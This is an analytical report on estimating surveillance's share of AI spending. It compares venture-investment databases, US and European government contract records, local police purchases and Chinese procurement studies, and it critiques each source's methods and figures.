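Much of the money went to China. Facial recognition accounted for 8.8% of the 486 Chinese AI start-ups that raised money between July 2018 and July 2019, or about 43 companies. Worldwide, it was not among the five most common areas, so it can't have made up more than 4.2% of companies. Its share of the money was higher because a few companies raised very large sums. SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, announced rounds of $600 million and $620 million in the spring of 2018, and its rival Megvii announced $750 million in May 2019. If Quid filed both companies under facial recognition, those three rounds, which total nearly $2 billion, made up more than two-fifths of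 the $4.7 billion.

The label no longer appears in the 2025 edition's list, which covers investment in 2024, or in the 2026 list. Neither edition gives a reason. At least three explanations are possible, and they have quite different implications.

One possible reason facial recognition is not listed is that investment in it shrank. The lists in the 2025 and 2026 editions both have exactly 25 areas, so they may show only the 25 largest. If so, and if Quid still tracks facial recognition as a separate category, that category received less in 2025 than the smallest area shown, which received $1.42 billion. SenseTime would no longer add to the private investment figure in any case, because it went public in Hong Kong in December 2021.

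Another possibility is that facial recognition companies still raise money but describe themselves differently. Quid's software groups companies by the language they use, so it would put a company that now offers "identity verification" or "video intelligence" in another group. American sanctions and bad publicity gave facial recognition companies good reason to change their descriptions.

The third is a change in where the money in the database comes from. Chinese start-ups received $16.6 billion (30%) of the $55.7 billion that AI start-ups raised in the year to July 2019. In 2025 they received $12.4 billion (3.6%) of $344.7 billion. The two editions use different thresholds for company size, but that can't account for such a large fall. If a fifth of all private AI investment in China in 2025 had gone to facial recognition, it would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the world share.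 The label's share of world investment could therefore have fallen sharply without any loss of interest in the technology within China.

Quid could settle much of this by applying the 2019 labels to the 2025 companies. Until someone does, we can't infer from the missing label that surveillance has declined, and the old 6.0% is a poor guide to the present.

### How far the databases disagree

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts AI venture capital in 2025 at $258.7 billion, which is $86 billion less than the AI Index figure. A comparison over several years is more revealing than the gap in one:

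| | OECD, from Preqin ($ billion) | AI Index, from Quid ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, 2021 | 257.3 | 145.4 |
| All AI, 2023 | 123.6 | 104.3 |
| All AI, 2025 | 258.7 | 344.7 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 35.3 | 170.9 |

The OECD's total for AI investment was 77% higher than Quid's in 2021 but 25% lower in 2025. By the OECD's figures, investment in 2025 had only returned to its 2021 level, while by Quid's it had more than doubled. A security company that raised the same amount in both years would therefore have kept its share of the OECD's total but lost more than half its share of Quid's.

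The totals differ partly because the OECD and Quid count different kinds of money. The OECD includes only venture capital, and it leaves out mergers and sales of existing shares between investors, since neither gives a start-up new money. Quid covers private financing more widely, and Stanford HAI explains in the 2026 appendix that Quid's definition of a private placement includes debt as well as shares. Including debt may well have raised Quid's total in 2025, because AI companies that build data centres borrow heavily, but it can't explain why Quid's total was so much lower in 2021.

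The different tests for AI might explain the change. The OECD's keywords include companies that work on driverless cars or predictive analytics, whatever they call themselves, while Quid's four terms include only companies that describe themselves in terms of AI. In 2021 many start-ups that used machine learning still advertised something else. By 2025 few would have left "AI" off their websites. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it fits the direction of the change.

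Deals added late explain less of the gap between the OECD's total and Quid's. Database companies often learn of deals months afterwards, and the OECD took its data on 9 January 2026, just after the year ended. It warns that Preqin often adds deals retroactively, especially small ones. But deals of up to $100 million made up only about 27% of the OECD's total, or $70 billion. Late additions of that size would have to add more than another $70 billion to close the gap. Quid's total for 2024 rose only half a percent between the 2025 edition and the next, from $150.8 billion to $151.5 billion, after it found 12 more deals.

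Databases also differ in how they treat undisclosed amounts. Quid lists 324 deals of unknown size in 2025. The average deal in the 2026 report matches the total divided by the other 5,181 deals, so the unknown ones evidently add nothing to the sum. CSET, whose investment figures rest on Crunchbase, fills in missing amounts with the median of similar deals, according to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024). The median AI deal in the OECD's data for 2025 was $5 million. At that size, Quid's 324 deals would add $1.6 billion, or about half a percent. At Quid's average of $66.5 million, they would add $21.5 billion, or 6%. The median is the safer guess, since companies have little reason to hide a very large round. But the choice could matter considerably for security firms if they are unusually secretive.

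The widest disagreement is over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code), where Quid's figure is nearly five times the OECD's. Quid looks for only three phrases, such as "generative AI" and "gen AI", whereas the OECD looks for at least 17, including "image generation" and "coding assistant". But the OECD searches only the description of each company's activities in Preqin, while Quid also searches websites. None of the OECD's phrases is "language model", so a developer whose entry calls it an AI research company could be missed. OpenAI's $40 billion round exceeds the OECD's whole figure for generative AI in 2025, so the OECD must have left OpenAI out of the category or recorded only part of the round. The OECD places three of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, under "IT infrastructure and hosting", although a company in that industry can also carry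 the generative AI tag.

If a keyword search can miss much of the money behind the best-known AI product, it can easily miss a company that sells cameras to police forces and prefers not to disclose it. In both databases, the largest single category serves many uses, including surveillance. The OECD puts 42% of AI venture capital in IT infrastructure and hosting, and Quid puts 42% of private investment in infrastructure, models, research and governance.

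A useful estimate of the security share is still possible despite these disagreements, as long as the numerator and denominator come from the same database. Dividing Quid's $15.1 billion for the three security labels by the OECD's total would give 5.9%, which isn't the security share for any actual set of companies.

### Money that never appears

All these databases cover only investment in private companies, which is part of what the world spends on AI. According to Our World in Data, the Crunchbase-based figures leave out grants, debt, government funding, companies' own research, and all investment by publicly traded companies. According to the OECD, businesses and governments in the European Union may have invested as much as €294 billion in AI-related assets in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year.

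The absence of listed companies from venture databases is especially serious for surveillance. Hikvision and Dahua, the large Chinese camera makers, are listed, as are Axon and Motorola Solutions, which supply American police forces with cameras and software, and Palantir, whose programs combine data for armies, immigration agencies and police. These companies can pay for new AI products out of revenue. When Motorola Solutions adds face matching to its cameras, there is no funding round for a venture database to record.

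State money is the other large gap, above all in China. Chinese central and local governments set up "guidance funds", which invest public money in companies to earn a return and advance the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI firms. Quid counts $131.8 billion of private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025. The two sums can't simply be added, because they cover different years and a state fund and a private investor may take part in the same round. Even so, private figures alone probably miss a large part of the money behind Chinese AI.

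The $184 billion isn't broken down by use. Local governments that run guidance funds also buy cameras and police software, so they might favour companies that make these products. They might equally put most of the money into chips and factories, which the national government has wanted for years. The private data could understate surveillance's share of Chinese AI investment in the first case and overstate it in the second.

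### Counting from named companies

Analysts can avoid the labels by listing surveillance and policing companies and adding up what each has raised. This method is slow and covers only companies the analyst already knows about, but it makes every decision visible.

Surveillance's share of venture funding can depend on how an analyst classifies a single company. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read licence plates, mostly to police forces and neighbourhood associations. In March 2025 it announced that it had raised $275 million, which is 0.08% of Quid's total for the year. Anduril, also American, makes drones and other weapons, as well as towers that watch the American border for people on foot. In June 2025 it announced a round of $2.5 billion, equal to almost half of everything under Quid's defence label. If an analyst counts only Flock as surveillance, the two companies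 add 0.08 percentage points to surveillance's share. If the analyst also counts all of Anduril's money, they add 0.8 points, ten times as much. Anduril doesn't announce how it divides its capital between weapons and towers.

A longer list would reduce the influence of any single company. It would also give a minimum for surveillance funding that doesn't depend on Quid's labels, if it included only companies whose main product identifies or tracks people. The maximum is much harder to find because it depends on companies missing from the list.

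Funding is also a poor guide to how many people a product affects. Clearview AI lets police compare a photograph of a stranger with billions of pictures the company collected from the internet. It became one of the best-known surveillance companies in the world, but raised $30 million in its 2021 funding round, about 0.02% of private AI investment that year. Clearview needed little capital because the pictures were free to collect and the software was cheap to copy. A company that installs cameras on thousands of street corners needs far more capital, even if it identifies fewer people.

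## What do American and European government contracts show?

Governments are the main customers for police, border and military technology, and they have to publish many of their contracts. These records track deployment more closely than venture funding does, since an agency usually buys a system to use it. In 2024 the US Defense Department accounted for about 74% of the money in federal AI contracts, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration and border agencies, for about 3%. Other counts broadly support the Defense Department figure. The dollar amount for Homeland Security is almost certainly too low, because the public descriptions of some large software purchases for immigration enforcement don't mention AI.

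### From a contract to a data point

When an American federal agency signs a contract, its staff file a record in the Federal Procurement Data System with the supplier, the amount, some codes and a short description of the purchase. They file another record each time they change the contract, for example to add or withdraw money. Some agencies, especially the Defense Department, also use "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules and often pay for prototypes. Grants appear on USAspending, a public website. In the European Union, public bodies must publish tenders above a certain value on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), and British bodies use several portals of their own.

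Stanford HAI identified AI contracts by searching contract descriptions for AI terms. Its team translated the European descriptions into English and built a dictionary of terms, using a model to suggest related words and reviewing the suggestions by hand. Other models then estimated how likely each match was to concern AI, and people read the matches that scored below 20%, along with every high-value tender. These checks can remove false matches, but they can't find contracts whose descriptions contain none of the terms.

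The analyst must also choose which amount to count. In May 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, ordered 25 software licences from Babel Street, along with tools that feed location and identity data into ICE's systems. ICE obligated $10.3 million, but the order could grow to $56.9 million if the agency takes up every option. European records often contain a third kind of amount, the ceiling of a framework agreement. A framework agreement sets the terms and maximum budget for several years of purchases before anyone knows how much the buyers will order.

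For the United States, Stanford HAI counts the money agencies obligate. It used to count obligations over an award's whole life, even if AI entered the contract late, which inflated the figures for early years. It now counts only what an agency obligates once AI appears in the record. The change lowered the total for 2013 to 2023 from $25.0 billion for contracts and grants in the previous edition of its report to $14.6 billion in the new one, even though the new total also includes other transaction agreements.

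### How grants change the share

Using the new method, Stanford HAI estimates federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, including $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $0.65 billion in other transaction agreements. In 2024 alone, agencies obligated $5.05 billion through grants and $810 million through contracts and other transaction agreements. A dash in the table means the agency is among the "others".

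| Department or agency | Share of contracts and similar agreements, 2024 | Share of grants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 74.1% | 2.2% |
| Treasury | 7.2% | – |
| Veterans Affairs | 5.1% | – |
| Health and Human Services | 3.6% | 41.6% |
| Homeland Security | 3.4% | – |
| NASA | 1.9% | – |
| National Science Foundation | – | 37.6% |
| Energy | – | 6.2% |
| Commerce | – | 5.3% |
| Agriculture | – | 3.4% |
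| Others | 4.8% | 3.7% |

Defense and Homeland Security together had 77% of the contract money, or about $627 million. Defense also had about $112 million in grants, which brings the two departments' total to $739 million, or 12.6% of the $5.86 billion in contracts and grants. This leaves out any AI grants from Homeland Security, but even if all the grants under "others" came from that department, the share would be only 15.8%.

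Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. *The procurement of innovation by the U.S. government*, a study of federal research contracts and grants, explains that agencies use contracts to get things for their own benefit and grants to support a public purpose. The 77% is therefore the better guide to who buys AI for the government's own use. The 12.6% also includes grants, which fund work such as university research that the government may never use itself. Stanford HAI mentions one AI grant for reading X-ray images of blood vessels and another for drones that monitor soil. The 77% is not defence's share of all American public spending on AI, because it leaves out grants, which are worth more than six times as much as the contracts.

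### A department is not a use

The contract shares are broken down by department, and departments buy AI for many purposes. Deltek, a company that sells data on government contracts, found in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* that Defense programmes drove a peak in AI spending in fiscal 2023. One of these programmes supported decisions in combat, but another was for "business operation services". The Defense Department also runs hospitals, payrolls and warehouses. Most of its 74% probably counts as security AI, broadly defined, but could include very little AI for watching people.

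Homeland Security is just as mixed. It includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, but also the Coast Guard and FEMA, the disaster relief agency. Some surveillance also takes place in other departments. The Treasury looks for money laundering and tax fraud, and the Justice Department includes the FBI. In 2023, the last year for which Stanford HAI lists Justice separately, Justice received 1.0% of AI contract money and Homeland Security 2.3%. Adding these shares gives a rough estimate of about 3% for federal policing and border control, but that includes disaster relief and leaves out the Treasury's investigators.

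### Testing the Homeland Security figure

Homeland Security's share of AI contracts in 2024 comes to about $27 million, which is hard to reconcile with what its agencies are known to buy.

The clearest case is ImmigrationOS, a system that ICE asked Palantir in April 2025 to build. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the system is meant to help ICE identify and arrest people it wants to deport, track people who leave on their own, and make deportations more efficient. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE awarded the $30 million contract without competition and renewed it in September, which brought its value to about $60 million.

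ImmigrationOS has no order of its own in the federal records. ICE added it by modifying an older Palantir order, according to *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the agency's notice justifying the purchase. Voidly, a website that republishes federal spending records, lists obligations of $150.7 million on that order by April 2026. The order's description covers "operations and maintenance (O&M) support services and custom enhancements" for a case-management system. It contains neither "AI" nor "ImmigrationOS", so a search for AI terms would miss the order. Modifications can have their own descriptions, so searching every modification might work better.

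In 2026 ICE placed another order with Palantir, worth $86.3 million, for its enforcement case-management system. The description in Voidly's copy of the record refers to "modernization and operational capability", again without mentioning AI. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, shows that the order runs for one year from May 2026 and that ICE has obligated the full amount. The order's codes classify the purchase as business software from a software publisher, but don't show what the software is for.

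This one order is more than three times as large as Homeland Security's AI total for 2024. If an order of the same size had counted as AI that year, and nothing else had changed, the department's share would have been 12.7% instead of 3.4%.

Mathews (2025) reported in *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* that Palantir has also begun work for a second immigration agency, US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Other suppliers' contracts are also hard to find by the method described above. The description of the Babel Street order mentions location and identity but not AI. ICE placed the order under an umbrella contract run by NASA, so sorting orders by the agency that runs the umbrella contract would put it under space exploration. Customs and Border Protection has bought border towers from Anduril, and officials can describe such a purchase without mentioning the towers'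 AI.

A search for AI contracts may find facial recognition only because "AI" is in the supplier's name. In September 2025, ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which would appear in any search for "AI" that includes suppliers' names. The same month, ICE agreed to pay about $3 million for Magnet Forensics tools that unlock phones and extract their contents. Those tools help with surveillance, but most of what they do doesn't depend on AI, so it may be right to leave them out of a count of AI contracts.

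The 3.4% can't be corrected simply by adding the missing purchases. Congress gave ICE far more money in July 2025, so orders from 2026 don't prove that the 2024 figure was wrong. The older Palantir order is better evidence because it dates from 2022. Without the $60 million for ImmigrationOS, it comes to about $90 million over roughly three and a half years, or about $25 million a year, which is nearly as much as Stanford HAI's figure for all of Homeland Security in 2024. But much of the money paid to maintain a database that officers search, and not everyone would call that AI.

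The search must also miss AI contracts in other departments. Stanford HAI counted $810 million in AI contracts and similar agreements across all suppliers in 2024, but Palantir alone reported about $1.2 billion in revenue from the US government that year. Revenue and obligations are different measures, and Palantir sells more than AI, but the comparison suggests that the search finds only part of the market. Much of Palantir's government work is for the military, so a fuller count would raise the Defense total as well. The dollar figure for Homeland Security's AI spending is therefore too low, but the department's share of the total could be too high or too low.

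### Why other counts are so much larger

Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $4.56 billion, 95% of it at the Defense Department, in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Their total is more than five times the $831 million that Stanford HAI originally reported for contracts in 2023.

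Nearly all of the gap comes from counting maximum values instead of obligations. Larson and colleagues found 226 contracts with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million. Together these could be worth $4.14 billion, or 91% of the total, but agencies had not obligated any money under them. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials set the ceilings at the highest amount they had authority to sign for, so that they could order work later. Obligations totaled $675 million, close to Stanford HAI's figure.

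Ceilings also make the Defense Department look more dominant. It had committed $557 million, according to TIME, or 83% of the obligations, but it accounted for 95% of the potential value.

The difference has since become much larger. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, Brookings, 2026) counts 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, with a potential value of $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8% of that value. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. A few very large agreements can produce such a total. ExecutiveGov's *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* reports that the ten largest defence AI awards of that fiscal year had a combined value of $38.3 billion.

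| Count | Period | Amount counted | Total ($ billion) | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Obligations | 0.81 | 74% |
| Deltek | Fiscal 2022–24 | Obligations | 5.6 | 72% |
| Larson and colleagues | To August 2023 | Obligations | 0.68 | 83% |
| Larson and colleagues | To August 2023 | Potential value | 4.56 | 95% |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | Potential value | 91.8 | 98.9% |

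The Defense share ranges from 72% to 83% across the counts of obligations, but the totals differ widely. Deltek's $5.6 billion is more than twice the $2.3 billion that Stanford HAI's charts imply for contracts and similar agreements from 2022 to 2024, although both used the same federal database. Journalists at Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in Defense AI contracts over two years, while Stanford HAI's percentages imply about $600 million in 2024 alone. Each team used its own search, and presumably its own standard for how much AI a contract must involve.

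The Brookings search is the simplest of these, since it looks only for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the contract description. It is easy to repeat, but it would miss the Palantir orders described above and may have included some contracts only because "AI" was in the supplier's name. AI Solutions, an aerospace engineering company, had 69 of the 472 contracts in the first Brookings dataset, more than any other supplier. If the search matched its name, up to 15% of the contracts in the dataset may have little to do with AI.

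The growth rates in the Brookings reports also need careful interpretation. Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966% between the second and third datasets, but the datasets cover different lengths of time. The third covers two and a half years, while the second covers about one year according to the 2024 report and nearly two according to the 2026 report. The second dataset's totals also seem to include older contracts, since Larson and colleagues count 657 contracts for the Defense Department but only 489 new ones across the whole government.

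Obligations are clearly better than potential values for estimating the application mix, because a large part of the potential value may never be spent. Potential values show what officials want permission to buy, which could be useful as an early sign of growth.

### European tenders

European contracts for AI came to about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The United Kingdom had $1.6 billion of this, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. About a third of the European total, $1.25 billion, dates from 2024. The American figure for that year was $810 million, with similar agreements included. Stanford HAI keeps the two regions separate because the European figures include the ceilings of framework agreements, and the records don't show how much of that money buyers went on to commit.

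The breakdown by buyer gives almost no information about the police. In 2024 the category "government, national agency or public authority" accounted for 62.7% of the money, health for 13.9% and education for 13.7%. An interior ministry that buys facial recognition would naturally fall into the first category, along with tax offices and statistics bureaus. A police force could also be among the "others", which accounted for 3.3%.

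The previous edition of Stanford HAI's report did list defence, which received 0.84% of European AI contract money in 2023, against 75% in the United States. Defence's share of Europe's $581 million was only about $5 million, half of what ICE obligated in its one order from Babel Street. Europe's armed forces surely spent more than that on AI, but European law has separate and looser publication rules for defence, and governments can keep sensitive contracts off the portals altogether. The 0.84% is therefore evidence that little European defence buying reaches TED.

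Small purchases are missing too. In 2024 a local authority in the EU generally had to publish a contract for goods or services on TED only if it was worth at least €221,000. A town that bought a few cameras with software for analysing the footage could easily stay below that. Published notices are also often poor. *FOPPA* (Potin, Labatut and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of 1.4 million French contract lots from TED and reports substantial problems in the data. The EU also introduced a new format for notices in 2023. *Updating "processing and consolidation of open data on public procurement in France"* (Deschamps, 2025) explains that an earlier French dataset could not be maintained after the change. European AI spending appears to have jumped in 2024, just after the format changed, so analysts should check whether part of the jump comes from the new format.

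Analysts could get a better breakdown by combining a search for AI with the codes that TED notices use for the thing bought, much as they can with patent codes. One of these codes is for video surveillance systems. They could also have a language model read each description and record its purpose. For the World Bank's dataset *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), researchers used GPT-5 to sort 6.1 million contracts from TED and two other sources. They identified 17,865 AI contracts, each labelled with a type of tool. A model can recognise an AI system even if the description never mentions AI, but if GPT-5 wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other contracts, it would produce about 6,100 false positives, equal to about a third of the final dataset.

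### State and local police

The American figures also cover only the federal government. This gap matters more for surveillance than for almost any other use of AI, because most American police officers work for cities, counties and states. The country has about 18,000 police agencies and no central record of what they buy. Researchers have to look through council minutes, local purchasing websites and the answers to public records requests. Some companies collect local purchase orders and sell access to them, but their coverage depends on which governments respond.

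Local purchases can be hard to find even in a city that publishes its contracts. A police department can avoid holding its own tender by ordering through a reseller or under an agreement that another government has already negotiated. It can also accept a free trial from a supplier or equipment from a private police foundation. Federal grants pay for some local technology, but the record of a "homeland security" grant to a state may not show that a county later used the money to buy cameras.

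The known contracts range from small to fairly large. Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate cameras, has typically charged around $3,000 a year per camera, so a small town may spend less on them than on a patrol car. In 2024 the Texas Department of Public Safety planned to spend about $5.3 million over five years on Tangles, a program that searches social media and can track phones' locations.

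If the 18,000 agencies spent an average of $50,000 a year on surveillance AI, about the price of 17 Flock cameras, the total would be $900 million. That would exceed the $810 million that Stanford HAI found in all federal AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, so surveillance would make up more than half of the two sums combined. The true average could be much lower, since many police departments have fewer than ten officers, and nobody has measured it in a representative sample.

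Suppliers' financial accounts offer only a rough check. The police supplier Axon had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, more than twice the federal AI contract total, but that includes sales of stun guns, body cameras and video storage, as well as sales abroad. Its revenue shows that the police technology market is large enough to change the American mix of AI applications considerably, but not how much of that market is AI.

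## What do Chinese procurement notices show?

Some of the most detailed evidence on police purchases of AI comes from China, because government bodies there publish their tenders and awards on a national website. Economists who collected the data found that from 2013 to 2019, public security bodies signed about 28,000 contracts with companies that make facial recognition software, roughly 7% of all the contracts these bodies signed. Neither figure measures surveillance's share of Chinese AI, because the economists counted purchases from only one kind of AI company.

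### From suppliers to contracts

A Chinese notice can contain much more than an American contract record. Besides the product, the price and the winning company, many notices have long annexes in which officials explain whom they want to watch and why. The notices also contain detailed technical information, and Haver's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* uses them to study how Chinese police acquire American technology. The notices are incomplete because China's procurement law exempts purchases that involve national security or state secrets.

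*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,997,105 contracts from the Chinese Ministry of Finance's database of procurement notices. It selects contracts by supplier, whereas Stanford HAI searched the descriptions of American contracts for AI terms. The researchers took the companies that Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese firms, lists as producers of facial recognition, and checked them by hand against their product lists. This gave 7,837 firms, of which 1,095 had won at least one government contract. Those 1,095 firms had 28,023 contracts with public security bodies and 6,557 with other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks.

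A search by supplier finds purchases whose descriptions don't mention AI, like ICE's orders from Palantir. But it also counts purchases that have little to do with AI, such as a police order for ordinary cameras from Hikvision, which is on the list of firms. The search can also miss AI that a listed firm sells through another company. If a telecoms company wins the contract for a city's whole camera network and buys the face-matching software from a listed firm, the contract is in the telecoms company's name.

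"Public security" is a broad category here, too. It covers the police, border control, national security units and the Communist Party commissions that oversee the courts and police. It also covers the offices that run "smart city" projects, which may buy traffic software as well as surveillance systems.

### The shares that can be calculated

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, a companion study based on the same database, give the total number of public security contracts of every kind as 410,510. The 28,023 contracts with facial recognition firms can therefore be compared with three totals:

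| Denominator | Number of contracts | Share that public security bodies signed with facial recognition firms |
|---|---|---|
| All government contracts in the database | 2,997,105 | 0.9% |
| All public security contracts | 410,510 | 6.8% |
| All government contracts with facial recognition firms | 34,580 | 81% |

The first two denominators include everything that governments buy, from furniture to building repairs. The third comes closest to a total for AI, but it covers only firms selected because they make facial recognition, which naturally sell a lot to the police. It leaves out companies that specialise in speech, medical imaging or language models. If governments signed as many contracts with those companies as with the facial recognition firms, and a tenth of those contracts were for public security, the share would fall from 81% to about 45% of all government AI contracts. Nobody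 knows the real numbers, so this only illustrates how much the share depends on the missing companies.

Even the 81% is doubtful, because the published paper contains two incompatible splits. Its summary table reports an average of 1.69 public security contracts and 2.29 other contracts with facial recognition firms per quarter in each prefecture (a large city and its surroundings, one level below a province), which makes the public security share 43%. Across the table's 8,167 observations, that is about 13,800 public security contracts and 18,700 others. The main analysis leaves out contracts with provincial and central bodies, which could explain why the table has fewer public security contracts than the 81% split, but not why it has nearly three times as many other contracts.

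The difference may arise because the table counts the smart city offices as ordinary government. Moving about 12,000 contracts from one group to the other would explain most of it. Beraja and colleagues have deposited their data in a public archive, so another researcher could check this. Until someone does, public security bodies could account for anywhere from two-fifths to four-fifths of these firms' government contracts.

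It is clearer that public security bodies buy from facial recognition firms unusually often. By the counts in the text, these firms won 6.8% of public security contracts and 0.25% of other government contracts. The counts in the table give a smaller but still large gap, about 3.4% compared with 0.7%.

All these shares are based on the number of contracts, but the database also records each contract's value, so anyone with access to it could calculate the shares by value.

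### Do protests lead police to buy AI?

*AI-tocracy* tests whether AI and authoritarian government strengthen each other. It was not designed to measure the mix of AI applications, but its results help to explain why police buy the technology. Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 reports of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news articles. They compared the unrest in each prefecture with police purchases in the next quarter. Their model allows for permanent differences between prefectures and for changes that affect the whole country.

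Police bought more AI after unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before it, increased most in the following quarter, and then fell back. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (about 18 events) preceded an increase in purchases of 0.20 standard deviations (about 0.7 contracts), or one extra contract for roughly every 27 events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. In the year after a police department bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and more of those it hired had desk jobs.

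If the effect is causal and proportional to the number of events, it can explain only a small part of the purchases. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, which would lead to about 0.09 extra contracts, or 5% of the 1.7 that its public security bodies signed. Most of these contracts must have had other causes, such as national surveillance programmes. (The exact percentage is uncertain, because the averages in the summary table imply nearly 19,800 events, more than twice the number in the text.)

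Unrest and purchases could also rise together for some other reason. A booming city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that changes the amount of unrest but should have no other effect on police purchases. When people protest elsewhere in China, local weather can influence whether people in a given city do so too. The team used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, then estimated the effect using only the unrest that these predicted. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, this would explain about 10% of purchases.

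The method has several weak points. Bad weather could affect purchases directly, for instance if a flood destroyed cameras. Beraja and colleagues found that weather alone did not predict purchases, which is reassuring, but it did not strongly predict unrest either. The instrument predicts unrest mainly by combining local weather with unrest elsewhere in China, and news of protests elsewhere might lead some police forces to buy more equipment. The model controls for any reaction that all prefectures share, but not for a stronger reaction in some of them.

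The estimate also depends on how a computer randomly splits the data during the calculation. The main result uses one split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the 0.20 found without using the weather. Police probably do buy more AI after unrest, but the larger estimates probably exaggerate the effect.

### Does the AI reduce later unrest?

Police who expect trouble buy more AI, so places with more AI could have more unrest even if the technology works. Beraja and colleagues got around this by asking whether AI weakens the link between weather and unrest. In simplified form, their model is

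unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

where "AI" is everything that local public security bodies have bought from facial recognition firms up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. All three are in standard deviations. They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average, the effect of the weather therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.69, or by a quarter. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, but the combination of cameras and AI had a larger effect than AI alone.

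The estimate of −0.23 has a standard error of 0.12, so it is borderline statistically significant, though somewhat stronger in some versions of the model. As a check, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as schools and hospitals, because those purchases should not prevent protests. They found no significant effect (−0.04). But the two estimates differ by only about 1.5 standard errors if treated as independent, so the check doesn't clearly show that police AI works differently from other government AI. Governments that buy a lot of police AI may also do other things to prevent unrest or keep it out of the news. The evidence that police AI prevents protests is weaker than the evidence that purchases follow unrest.

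### How police contracts affect commercial products

Beraja and colleagues also studied firms whose first government contract came from a public security body in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms registered about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers.

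Any government contract might help a company grow, so Beraja and colleagues also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a different kind of public body in a place with similar unrest. The firms with police contracts still registered almost ten more products. But the difference fell to four, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers controlled for the size of the firm and the contract. They consider that version too strict, because a contract helps a firm partly through the money it brings. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the difference remained significant even with these controls.

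The companion study tests a more specific explanation, that police contracts give companies data. Facial recognition software needs many pictures of the same faces from different angles, and street cameras supply them. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* describes access to such data as a key advantage for Chinese companies that work with the police. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman couldn't see how much data each company received, so they used the number of high-resolution cameras per resident as a stand-in. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had an above-median number of cameras per resident when it signed.

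Firms whose first police contract was data-rich released about two more commercial products over the next three years than firms whose first contract was data-scarce. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Because all the firms had police contracts, this comparison is better than one between firms with and without them. But the places with many cameras, where firms got data-rich contracts, may differ in other ways, and a contract there doesn't prove that the firm could keep the footage or use it to develop other products.

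The economists labelled 13,000 registered software products by hand and trained a neural network on most of them to sort software by intended customer. A "real time monitoring system on main traffic routes" counted as government software and a "visual recognition system for smart retail" as commercial. Products with no clear customer went into a general category. The network identified the intended customer correctly in 72% of test cases.

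These labels give another partial breakdown of applications. Of the software that the facial recognition firms registered, 30% was for governments, 41% was commercial and 29% was general. More than a quarter of the labels were wrong, so each share could be far from the true figure, and the network was known to put too many products in the general category. The split is also by customer rather than by use. Traffic software for a city may not identify anyone, while a shop can use commercial software to track its customers.

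The same labels suggest that the contract database misses some sales. About 27% of the software from firms with no recorded government contract was labelled as being for governments. The network must have mislabelled some of these products, and some firms may have hoped for contracts they never got. Others may have sold to governments through resellers or under contracts missing from the database.

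### What local governments plan to buy

In 2020 ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, published an analysis of about 76,000 surveillance procurement notices and related documents dated from 2004 to May 2020. Its reporters read individual notices closely, which makes it easier to see what a contract in the economists' data might contain.

Purchases peaked in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the country's total, bought surveillance equipment. Facial recognition spread later than ordinary cameras. Only one award notice from 2009 used the phrase "human face", compared with about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019.

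The 28,023 public security contracts in *AI-tocracy* average about 4,000 a year, more than eight times the 470 notices from 2019. The two collections don't cover exactly the same purchases, and a notice can describe facial recognition in other words. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the contracts with facial recognition firms were for something else, such as ordinary cameras. The 6.8% figure is therefore better described as the share of public security contracts that went to facial recognition companies, rather than the share that paid for facial recognition.

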